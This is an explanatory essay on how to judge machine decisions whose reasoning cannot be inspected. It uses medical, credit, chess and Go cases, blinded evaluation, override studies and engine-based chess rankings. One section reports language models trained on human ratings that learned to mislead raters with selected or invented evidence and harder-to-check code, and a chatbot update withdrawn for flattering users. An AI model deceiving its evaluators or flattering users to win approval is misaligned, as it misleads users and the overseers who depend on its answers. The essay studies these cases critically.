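# Judging machine decisions whose reasoning cannot be inspected

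## What it means to judge a decision without seeing the reasoning

A decision is opaque when the person, group or program judging it cannot follow the reasoning that produced it. Machines now make many decisions like this, including in medicine and lending. The people who receive them need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones without retracing the machine's reasoning.

A doctor is treating a man whose prostate cancer has not spread. He will have radiotherapy, and the doctor can add about four months of hormone therapy. The hormones lower the chance that the cancer spreads, but most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant spread. The hormones can also cause hot flashes, loss of libido and loss of muscle, and they may harm the heart and the brain. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang et al., 2023) describes a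 program for this choice. It cuts the scanned biopsy into squares of 256 by 256 pixels and passes them through a neural network, a program that computes its output from numerical weights set during training. It then combines the resulting image features with clinical data to produce a single score. A patient who scores above a cutoff is labeled positive, meaning he is likely to benefit from the hormones. Nobody specified which features of the tissue the network should use, and the ones it uses have no names, so a doctor who sees a positive result must decide whether to prescribe the hormones without being able to look those features up and compare them with the slide.

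### Secrecy, size and skill

Much of the philosophical literature starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. As *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) states it, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything in the system that matters for understanding it. The same program can therefore be opaque to a doctor and clear to an engineer, or opaque in an emergency and clear after a week's study. Regulators also consider time. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets this condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have the time.

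Reasoning can be out of a judge's reach for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest obstacle to seeing the reasoning is secrecy, when someone has the reasoning in a usable form but withholds it, often to protect a trade secret. Disclosure removes this obstacle, even if only a court sees the reasoning. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a dispute in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low, and Dun & Bradstreet did not give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and how. A firm that claims a trade secret must hand the material to a court or supervisory authority, which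 then decides how much the customer may see.

Size is a different obstacle, and the same ruling touches on it. According to the Court, merely handing over an algorithm is not a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". A neural network's reasoning consists of multiplications, additions and other elementary operations, most of which a schoolchild could check one at a time. But there are more relevant steps than a human can follow, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains in setting out Humphreys' view. A person who checked one operation per second nonstop would need eleven and a half days for a million of them and almost 32 years for a billion. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), and merely reading out a hundred billion numbers at that pace would take some 3,170 years. Even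 then, the reader would not know the reason for the answer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the term "inference opacity" for cases where experts can inspect the whole model but cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Disclosing more does not solve this problem. A shorter account might help, but it would be separate from the computation, and someone would have to show that the two match.

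A judge may lack the skill to follow a machine's reasoning even when it is short and fully disclosed. For example, a machine may print a complete ten-page proof in a branch of mathematics that the reader has never studied. More pages would not help this reader, but training or a colleague from the field would. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adopts a scheme from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who likewise says that governments and courts can call on experts to deal with systems that take special skill to understand. This does not work when no available expert can follow the reasoning either. Chesterman calls the need for special skill "complexity opacity", though the term could be confused with size, and he puts deep learning under "natural opacity".

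A judge who can see all of the reasoning may still be unable to follow it, either because the judge lacks the skill or because there is too much of it. These two causes are easy to confuse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who are fully competent to understand how a machine works may still fail because it has too many connections and weights to go through. More training would help a judge follow a difficult proof, but it would not help with a network of that size.

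A decision can be opaque in several ways at once. Suppose a court orders a lender to open its files, and the files contain a network with ten million weights. The network is no longer secret, but the loan applicant still cannot tell why the decision was made. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes avoidable opacity, such as secrecy or poor documentation, which institutions can and should reduce, from opacity that remains when experts have full access. In the second case, anyone judging the decision has to rely on something other than the reasoning.

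### A good decision and a good result

The most obvious substitute is what happened next, and a small bet shows why it can mislead. Someone offers a wager on one roll of a fair die. The stake is €10. If a six comes up, the bettor gets the stake back and €30 on top; otherwise the stake is lost. A six has one chance in six, so on average the bet is worth

(1/6 × €30) − (5/6 × €10) = €5.00 − €8.33 = −€3.33.

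The bettor accepts, rolls a six and makes a €30 profit. It was still a bad decision, because anyone who took the same bet 600 times should expect to lose about €2,000. Fair odds would have paid €50 for a six.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information available at the time. The outcome depends on luck as well as on the choice. People still tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, a habit psychologists call outcome bias.

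The phrase "information available at the time" matters when the judge and the decider have different information. Suppose the bettor has tested the die and found that it is loaded so that six comes up half the time. The bet is now worth (1/2 × €30) − (1/2 × €10) = +€10. A bystander who assumes the die is fair will conclude that the bet is foolish, and her arithmetic will be correct given that assumption. Someone judging an opaque decision is often in the bystander's position. An image-reading program may rely on a real pattern in the tissue that no pathologist has described, or on a quirk of the scanner, and the doctor would see the same recommendation in either case.

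In the prostate case, the outcome is even less informative than in the bet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among 100 men like this patient the cancer would spread in 10 after radiotherapy alone and in 5 if they also had hormones, and that the hormones never cause spread. If all 100 take hormones, 95 escape spread, but 90 of those would have escaped it anyway. A doctor who finds one of the 95 in good health fifteen years later cannot tell whether the hormones prevented spread in that man. Better records would not help, because nobody can observe the same man with and without the hormones. The quality of the decision also depends on more than these chances. All 100 men risk side effects so that five avoid spread, and two well-informed patients could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

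### Ground truth, track records and two ways of scoring

Ground truth is the correct answer a judge can score a decision against, where one exists and someone knows it. The FDA uses the term in its decision summary for ArteraAI Prostate, Artera's program for estimating a patient's ten-year risks from biopsy images. There it means the distant metastases and prostate cancer deaths that occurred among the patients whose data trained the program. The FDA authorised the program for these risk estimates, but not for predicting who will benefit from hormone therapy.

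The two tasks differ in what a judge can ever learn about a single patient. A hospital can record whether a man's cancer spread within ten years, but not whether hormones would have made the difference for him. A randomised trial can show whether hormones help a group of men, though not whether they help any one of them. Spratt and colleagues therefore tested their program on a trial that had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without hormones. This let them compare the two treatments among the men the program had marked positive, and again among the rest.

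A track record is a set of past decisions together with their known outcomes. A hospital that has followed a program's advice for two years may have hundreds of decisions on file but no track record for ten-year survival, because those outcomes are not yet known.

Outcome-based evaluation scores a system only by the results of its decisions, while process-based evaluation scores it by the steps it took or reported. The two scores can differ widely, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, so a teacher who marks only answers gives full credit. A teacher who marks the working gives none, because it shows a faulty method that would also turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

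Opacity hinders process-based evaluation. With a large network, the judge has at best the steps that the machine reports, which may not be the steps it took. Outcome-based evaluation doesn't require access to the reasoning, but it does require data on outcomes. In practice, regulators ask for some evidence of both kinds. In its guidance on advice software, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations and the results of the clinical studies that validated them, so that doctors can judge how the software is likely to perform on their own patients. The prostate program could not use the exemption covered by this guidance because it analyses medical images, but the doctor using it would want both kinds of information.

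### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a machine is any good could be asking at least three things: whether a particular decision was good, whether the system is reliable on decisions of that kind, or how skilled it is in general.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, offers a notation that keeps them apart. A task is a collection of instances, for example mazes of many sizes. Write μ for one instance, p(μ) for how often it turns up, and ψ(μ) for the system's expected score on it, such as the share of attempts in which it solves that maze. The question about a single decision concerns one response to one μ. Reliability can then be taken as the average score over the instances that actually turn up:

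reliability = Σ p(μ) × ψ(μ).

General skill is whatever underlying ability explains the scores, for instance the size of maze that the system can solve dependably.

Suppose a system solves 99% of small mazes and 20% of large ones. If 90% of the mazes are small, its reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911, or about 91%. If only half are small, its reliability falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.595, or about 60%, even though its ability on each size is unchanged. Reliability therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the system, so a hospital that adopts a program because of its reliability at another hospital is assuming that the two have similar patients.

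We may be able to answer any one of the three questions without being able to answer the other two. For example, if a machine of unknown origin outputs 83 times 97 as a factorization of 8,051, we can confirm the answer with one multiplication. We still wouldn't know how often the machine factors numbers correctly, let alone what else it can do.

For the prostate program, by contrast, a trial can show how men marked positive fare as a group with and without hormones, but not whether the program was right about this one patient. General skill hardly matters here, since the program does only one thing.

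A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can see that a player has beaten many strong opponents and infer that the player is strong, but cannot tell whether the twenty-third move of the last game was a good one. The wins also don't establish that the player handles every type of position dependably, because a strong player may win before the awkward types arise. Burden asks what to make of a chess computer that could defeat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur, and whether such a machine is "good at chess". Its record against champions would be a poor guide for anyone planning to use it against amateurs.

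The doctor has to judge one recommendation but has, at best, evidence about the program's overall reliability. Often the only option is to judge the recommendation by that reliability, and this can be sound. If the program is right 91 times in 100 on a certain mix of patients, and nothing distinguishes this patient from the mix, then it is reasonable to be 91% confident in the recommendation. If the doctor has grounds to think this patient is the kind of case the program handles less well, like the large mazes, the figure to use is 20%. Burden argues that evaluation is in this sense a form of prediction, because calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting that it will do acceptably on new cases.

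People can't inspect a colleague's neurons, as Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out in an article for Warwick Business School, and they judge their colleagues on other evidence. The judge of a machine can start by checking whatever can be checked in the decision itself, then ask for an explanation. The judge can then tally how past decisions turned out and, where the machine states probabilities, compare its forecasts with events. If outcomes are missing, the judge can still test whether the machine's answers to related questions can all be true together. If there is no fixed scale to score against, the judge can have the machine compete against other players or systems and estimate its skill from who wins.

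## Judging a single decision by looking at it

The easiest way to judge a machine's decision is to look at it and ask whether it seems good. Sometimes that is enough. For example, one multiplication can confirm a factorisation. More often, the judge compares the decision with what a competent person would have done. A machine that works differently from people will sometimes depart from that standard for good reasons and sometimes by mistake, so the judge can mistake a bad decision for a deep one or a good decision for a blunder. There are famous examples from both chess and Go, though the evidence for the chess story is weaker than its fame suggests.

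### A rook move that may have been a bug

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that it searched between 100 million and 200 million positions per second. Kasparov won the first game. The move list in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows that on its 44th move Deep Blue moved a rook to Kasparov's back rank. Kasparov then pushed a pawn to within one square of promotion, and the game ended.

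Fifteen years later, the statistician Nate Silver published an explanation of the rook move that he had got from Campbell. In Finley's (2012) retelling in *Wired*, the program could not select a move, a bug made it pick one at random, and Kasparov took the strange result for a sign of superior intelligence. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quotes Silver as saying that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". By this account, Kasparov believed that the machine was looking much further ahead than any person could.

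The claim about the bug rests on the recollection of one designer, who was in a position to know but was speaking to one author long after the match. The press accounts all go back to that recollection. In the comments under Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), a poster signing as Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with IBM's team, writes that every move appears in the computer's logs as its preferred line just before it was played. The poster was answering suspicions about game 2. If the same holds for game 1, a random pick is less likely, although a fallback routine might have left the same trace.

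The evidence for what Kasparov thought is weaker. Finley attributes the remark about superior intelligence to Campbell, while Boyd (2015) attributes it to Nate Silver, and neither quotes Kasparov. Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, reports a more cautious claim from Campbell, that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Two computer scientists, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, described Kasparov as exuberant after game 1 and judged that the machine's play had exactly matched his expectations. Their account of the game omits the 44th move. The stronger claim that Deep Blue won the match only because of the bug appears as speculation in The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Finley doubts it because Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik also failed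 to win later matches against the program Fritz, under rules more favorable to the human player.

### The admired move from the next game

Some retellings confuse the rook move with a different one. Finley places the baffling move at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second, and applies to it grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for a refined way of "defending while ahead". That praise cannot describe the 44th move of game 1, because Deep Blue was not ahead and lost one move later. The chess journalist Albert Silver connects Seirawan's remark with game 2, where it fits.

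In game 2 Deep Blue had a chance to win pawns with its queen. Instead it exchanged a pawn on move 36, and on move 37 it placed a bishop where it shut out Kasparov's counterplay. Writers disagree about which move was remarkable, but they are discussing the same idea. Kasparov lost the game and suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he could not reconcile the bishop move with how he "knew" computers played chess. Weeks later he praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger".

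According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of its usual three. It first preferred the queen move, but a longer search lowered the value of that line because Kasparov would have got real compensation for the lost pawns. The bishop move kept the advantage without giving him that compensation. Albert Silver later gave the position before move 36 to three much stronger programs, and all of them chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. One of them, Komodo 8, also found a good way to continue after the queen move, so Deep Blue's choice was strong but not the only good one.

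Analysis that anyone can repeat with a chess program therefore gives good support to the claim that Deep Blue played an excellent move in game 2. Kasparov recognised that the move was good but misjudged where it came from. Near the end of the same game, the machine moved its king to the wrong square and allowed a draw by perpetual check. Kasparov missed the draw and resigned.

### A Go move that looked like a mistake

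In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of game 2 it placed a black stone just beneath a lone white stone, in a largely open area on the right of the board. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room, came back and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had spent months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers, also found the move odd. After about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the black stones already on the board and called it beautiful.

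The initial misjudgment is well documented, since the commentators made it in a live broadcast and reporters quoted them the same day. There is much less evidence for the popular claim that the move won the game. AlphaGo did win, but as with the lucky six, the result does not show that the choice was good. Later Go programs, far stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, rate move 37 as good but not as the only good choice, and their estimate of who was winning hardly changes when it is played. They also rate Lee's reply as good.

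AlphaGo had already played one strange-looking move that turned out to be good, but the rest of the match shows how little observers could tell about a move from its strangeness alone. In game 4, Lee played a brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo answered with what Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) calls a mistake, and Lee won. In game 5, a commentator thought AlphaGo's 48th move resembled that mistake. AlphaGo won this time, and Google could say only that the move looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea.

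### How much a baffling move should change the judge's mind

Bayes' rule shows why. It applies when a judge is weighing two hypotheses and then observes something that bears on them:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the second is true).

Suppose the machine is either strong or faulty, and the judge starts out thinking each equally likely. A strong machine baffles experts on 1 move in 20, because it sometimes sees what they miss. A faulty one baffles them on 1 move in 15, because it also makes senseless moves. These figures are invented, but they capture the difficulty that both kinds of machine produce moves that experts cannot explain. After one baffling move the odds in favour of strength are

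1 × (1/20 ÷ 1/15) = 0.75,

and the probability is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. The judge began at 50%, so the move that everyone is talking about has shifted the belief by seven percentage points.

Counting several baffling moves helps less than one might expect, because the ordinary moves are evidence too. Over a game of 60 moves, a strong machine would baffle the experts about three times and a faulty one about four times. Each ordinary move raises the odds that the machine is strong slightly, by a factor of (19/20) ÷ (14/15), or about 1.018. If we treat the moves as independent, a game with three baffling moves and 57 ordinary ones leaves the judge 54% confident that the machine is strong. With four baffling moves, that falls to 46%. A judge who remembers only the baffling moves will be far too pessimistic about the machine.

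The result would be different if the judge could find something that the two machines do at very different rates. Suppose that after an hour's analysis an expert can show that the move loses a piece. A strong machine might make such a move once in 1,000 and a faulty one once in 50. The odds that the machine is strong then fall from 1 to 0.05, which is a probability of just under 5%. A demonstrated flaw is much stronger evidence than a move the judge doesn't understand, because strong machines rarely make the first kind of move and often make the second.

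The judge may also want to know whether this move is good. Suppose 8 in 10 of a strong machine's baffling moves are good, against 3 in 10 for a faulty one. After one baffling move, the chance that the move is good is 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.3, or 51%. If the judge had been 95% sure before the game that the machine was strong, the same calculation would give 77%. The increase comes entirely from what the judge knew before looking at the move.

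The chess record offers a rough check on these invented rates. In 1997 the grandmaster John Nunn annotated the Deep Blue games, and Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, had Komodo analyse several moves that Nunn had criticised. Komodo chose the same move as Deep Blue in three of five cases, all from game 4: a pawn move that Nunn found extremely odd and without visible purpose, the knight move that followed, which he thought showed the machine floundering, and the pawn advance after that, which he called very ugly. Komodo rejected a fourth move from the same game. The fifth, a king move from game 3 that Nunn attributed to the lack of a plan, was never among Komodo's top choices, though its analysis did not show that the move did any harm.

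Five positions picked for an article are far too few to give a rate. Komodo's evaluations can also be wrong, and as another search program it may share some of Deep Blue's tendencies. Even so, in these positions a strong grandmaster's disapproval of a move was poor evidence that a better player would disapprove too.

Admiration can mislead in the same way. Deep Blue had gained its reputation from a few spectacular moves. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Kramnik writes that he went through all the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop, in preparation for his own match, and that he had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger. Where a move required deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and where the choice was positional, Fritz usually chose a slightly better move.

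### Hiding who made the decision

Kasparov and the Go commentators knew they were looking at a machine's move. Knowing the source can raise or lower a judge's opinion before they consider the decision itself. Hiding the source prevents this, and Stanford researchers in medicine and computing did so almost half a century ago.

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules and could print the ones it had applied, so it was much less opaque than a neural network. In earlier tests, experts knew that the advice came from a computer, so they may have been judging the idea of a computer giving advice rather than the advice itself. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan, Wraith and colleagues (1979) had experts assess the advice without knowing that it came from a computer.

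A test of MYCIN used ten difficult cases of meningitis, with ten prescriptions for each. One prescription came from MYCIN, five from infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each from a research fellow in the field, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight infectious disease experts from other institutions read each case and wrote down what they would prescribe. They then rated the ten prescriptions without knowing who had written them, marking each as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

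Eight raters each judged ten cases, so a prescriber could earn at most 80 favourable ratings. MYCIN earned 52, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists earned between 34 and 50, and averaged 55.5%. The treatments actually given earned 46, the junior doctor's 36 and the student's 24. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism.

MYCIN's 65% is a good result next to the specialists' scores, since the experts rejected even more of one another's prescriptions. If the raters had seen only MYCIN's prescriptions, readers would naturally have concluded only that experts reject a third of its advice. Blinding stopped the raters from applying a special standard to the computer, and the human prescriptions showed what score a competent doctor could expect from this panel. The student's 30% shows that the raters could tell weak prescriptions from strong ones. If everyone had scored about 60%, MYCIN's result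 would have been very little evidence that its prescriptions were good.

The study doesn't show how much blinding alone affected the ratings, because the raters did not score the same prescriptions with the names showing. It also covered only ten patients, so MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist doesn't establish that it was better. The ratings also measured agreement among experts, so if all eight raters had shared a mistaken belief about meningitis, they would have marked down a prescription that avoided the mistake. Blinding would not have changed the minds of commentators who objected to AlphaGo's move 37 because they thought good players don't play there.

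### Decisions trained to win approval

MYCIN's developers wrote its rules to treat infections, and nobody had adjusted the program to please the panel. Many language models, however, go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This should make the model more accurate if the raters can recognise correct answers, but it will also reward wrong answers that look correct if the raters can't tell the difference.

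In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known answers. After the training, the models convinced people more often without getting more answers right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers to the reading questions with selected or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty code that was harder to check.

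A group that later reviewed the code behind this result reported on the forum LessWrong that serious errors had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the group corrected the errors for one of the experiments, it did not find the effect. The percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of what such training normally does, let alone of what it does to current models.

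An incident in a commercial product gives the underlying worry better support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable. People judging one pleasant answer at a time had little chance of noticing a fault that showed only across many answers.

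Judges who know the problem thoroughly are harder to satisfy. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged both results and rejected them. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

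These authors had already worked on the same questions, an advantage the Go commentators lacked, so they could compare the agents' choices with approaches they had tried themselves. That familiarity may also make judges less open to approaches they did not take, though two papers are too few to show how often this happens. Few people who receive a machine's decision have already spent months on the problem.

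### When the judge may overrule the machine

A doctor or a court can usually override a program's recommendation, but this helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a program chooses between two options and is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a supervisor reverses 20 of its decisions. If the supervisor picks those 20 at random, about 18 will have been correct and 2 wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to about 74.

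Now suppose that the supervisor is perceptive, and the 20 reversals include 8 of the program's 10 errors. The other 12 reversals spoil correct decisions, so the total falls from 90 to 90 + 8 − 12 = 86, even though the supervisor caught most of the errors. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding improves on the program only when more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. With 10 reversals, 7 of them justified, the total would rise to 94. A supervisor has to be more selective with a more accurate program because fewer of its decisions are wrong.

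Bail judges in the United States have faced this task for years. They decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, often with a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts misconduct, such as failing to appear in court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges improve on the algorithm when they depart from its recommendation. They could not compare the decisions directly, because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The economists instead compared strict and lenient judges, who face similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random.

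They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on what set this group apart is only suggestive, but these judges appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, and to react less strongly to dramatic details in a case.

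*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, looked more promising. Explanations from the AI system made no clear difference.

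Whether people and a program did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the program alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the program alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the program's answer is better than their own. The people judging hotel reviews did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding who was right when they disagreed with a program that was usually correct.

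Most of those experiments used AI systems that predate today's language models, but results with newer systems also vary. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested how 92 doctors would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group without them. The models in both studies are now old, but the second study still shows that people can gain little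 from a model that performs well alone, because they and the model first have to exchange the right information.

The case for overriding a machine's decision is clearest when a person has relevant information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may reasonably predict that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury is decisive and the formula could not take it into account. A person can make this kind of override without being better than the machine at weighing the evidence they share.

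In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the system did not use. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen in the same image. The economists concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the machine than to have one assist the other.

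An override can be unsound even when the person making it has information that the program lacks. Almost any case contains some such detail, and the bail judges who reacted to dramatic facts may well have thought they had found a broken leg. A useful test is whether the detail would change the decision even if the program's assessment of everything else were correct. The doctor in the prostate case might know that the patient has severe heart disease, and could then accept the program's positive result but still decide against hormones because of the risk to the heart. A doctor who overrides the program because the biopsy doesn't look dangerous is in a weaker position, because the program examined the same slide and the doctor would need evidence of reading it more accurately.

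## What a judge weaker than the machine can establish

A doctor who reads biopsies less accurately than a program has little basis for overruling it on a single slide. But after hundreds of slides, the doctor might be able to tell which of two programs is more accurate, even if both are more accurate than the doctor. Researchers have studied this in chess, with a computer as the weaker judge.

### Ranking champions with a weaker program

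In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko revisit their 2006 comparison of fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz, who played in the first title match in 1886, to Vladimir Kramnik. They scored the players' moves rather than relying on match results, because many of the players never met and the general standard of play rose over the century. To score the moves, they used Crafty, an open-source chess program rated no higher than 2620, which was below many of the players it assessed.

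Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the calculation. In each position from the twelfth move on, Crafty searched 12 plies ahead, a ply being one move by one side. It then gave a number, measured roughly in pawns, to its own preferred move and to the move the champion had played. A player's score is the average gap between the two:

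score = sum of |value of Crafty's move − value of the move played| ÷ number of moves analysed.

For example, if Crafty rates its own move at +0.50 and the player's at +0.30, the gap is 0.20. A player who matches Crafty on three moves and has that gap on a fourth scores 0.05, and lower is better. Guid left out positions where Crafty rated both moves at more than two pawns in either side's favor. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may gamble.

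José Raúl Capablanca came first with 0.101 and Kramnik second with 0.107. Max Euwe came second to last with 0.173 and Steinitz last with 0.226. The other ten were close together, between 0.127 and 0.160.

Many readers objected that Crafty was too weak for the job. If Garry Kasparov found a move whose point was too deep for Crafty's search to find, the method would count it as an error. Some readers also suspected that Crafty would favour players of about its own strength. *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, by other researchers who score players with chess programs, called Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself counterintuitive and said that it "needs to be justified". Riis, in *Review of "Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions"*, took the 2006 paper as claiming to identify the best player of all time. Guid disclaims that aim in his thesis and asks only whether a program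 can rank players sensibly.

### What changed with a different referee

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) answered the objection by repeating the analysis with the program set to each search depth from 2 to 12 plies. A program that looks fewer moves ahead plays much worse, and at shallow depths a single ply can make a difference of more than 200 rating points. The scores changed with depth, but players whose scores were well separated from the rest mostly kept their ranks. Even a search of two or three plies, extended to settle pending captures, ranked the players fairly well.

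To test stronger referees, Guid and Bratko (2011) compared Crafty with three better programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They gave these programs at least 1,000 positions from each of Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions as a control group. Every program, at every depth, ranked Capablanca first, then the control group, Euwe and Steinitz.

Crafty and Rybka 3 ordered some players with similar scores differently. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at all search depths, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov. Bobby Fischer, eleventh on Crafty's list, did much better with Rybka 3. Guid and Bratko concluded that a program's style can affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

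The swap between Karpov and Kasparov is unsurprising, because their scores on Crafty's list were only 0.002 apart. The thesis found statistically reliable differences for just over half of the 91 pairs of champions, and this pair was not among them. Fischer's place was also uncertain, because his title matches supplied only about 600 usable positions, compared with more than 5,000 for Karpov. The method can therefore separate players who differ clearly, but it is little help when their scores are close.

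Capablanca's first place may partly reflect his preference for quiet positions, where large errors are rare. Guid estimated the difficulty of a position from how often Crafty changed its preferred move as it searched deeper, and how much each change mattered. He then calculated how the champions would have scored if they had all faced the same mix of positions. With Capablanca's mix, Kramnik moves narrowly ahead, 0.099 to 0.101. With the mix faced by Mikhail Tal, who sought complicated positions, Kramnik leads 0.109 to 0.118, and Fischer rises to fifth.

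Capablanca kept his lead when three stronger programs did the scoring, but lost it when Guid adjusted for the difficulty of the positions. An even stronger program would not have revealed this, because the problem was what the score measured. The adjustment relies on Crafty's estimate of difficulty, and Guid and Bratko consider the question unresolved.

### Why a fallible referee can get the order right

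The thesis explains the stability of the ranking with a simple model. Suppose each position has one best move and ten inferior ones. Player A finds the best move 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and the referee also finds it 70% of the time. Anyone who errs picks one of the ten inferior moves at random, and the errors are independent. The referee credits a player when both choose the same move, which happens when both are right or when both pick the same wrong move. For A this gives

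0.9 × 0.7 + (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.633.

The referee therefore reports 63.3% for A, 56.6% for B and 49.9% for C. These figures are far too low but in the right order. The referee does not favour C, who is exactly as strong as the referee and still comes last. In this model, a referee only needs to do better than random choice, which with eleven moves means being right more than one time in eleven (about 9%).

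Many practical decisions offer only two options, such as whether to grant a loan. If the referee and a player are both wrong about such a decision, they must agree, so chance agreement is more common. Let p be the player's accuracy and r the referee's:

agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r).

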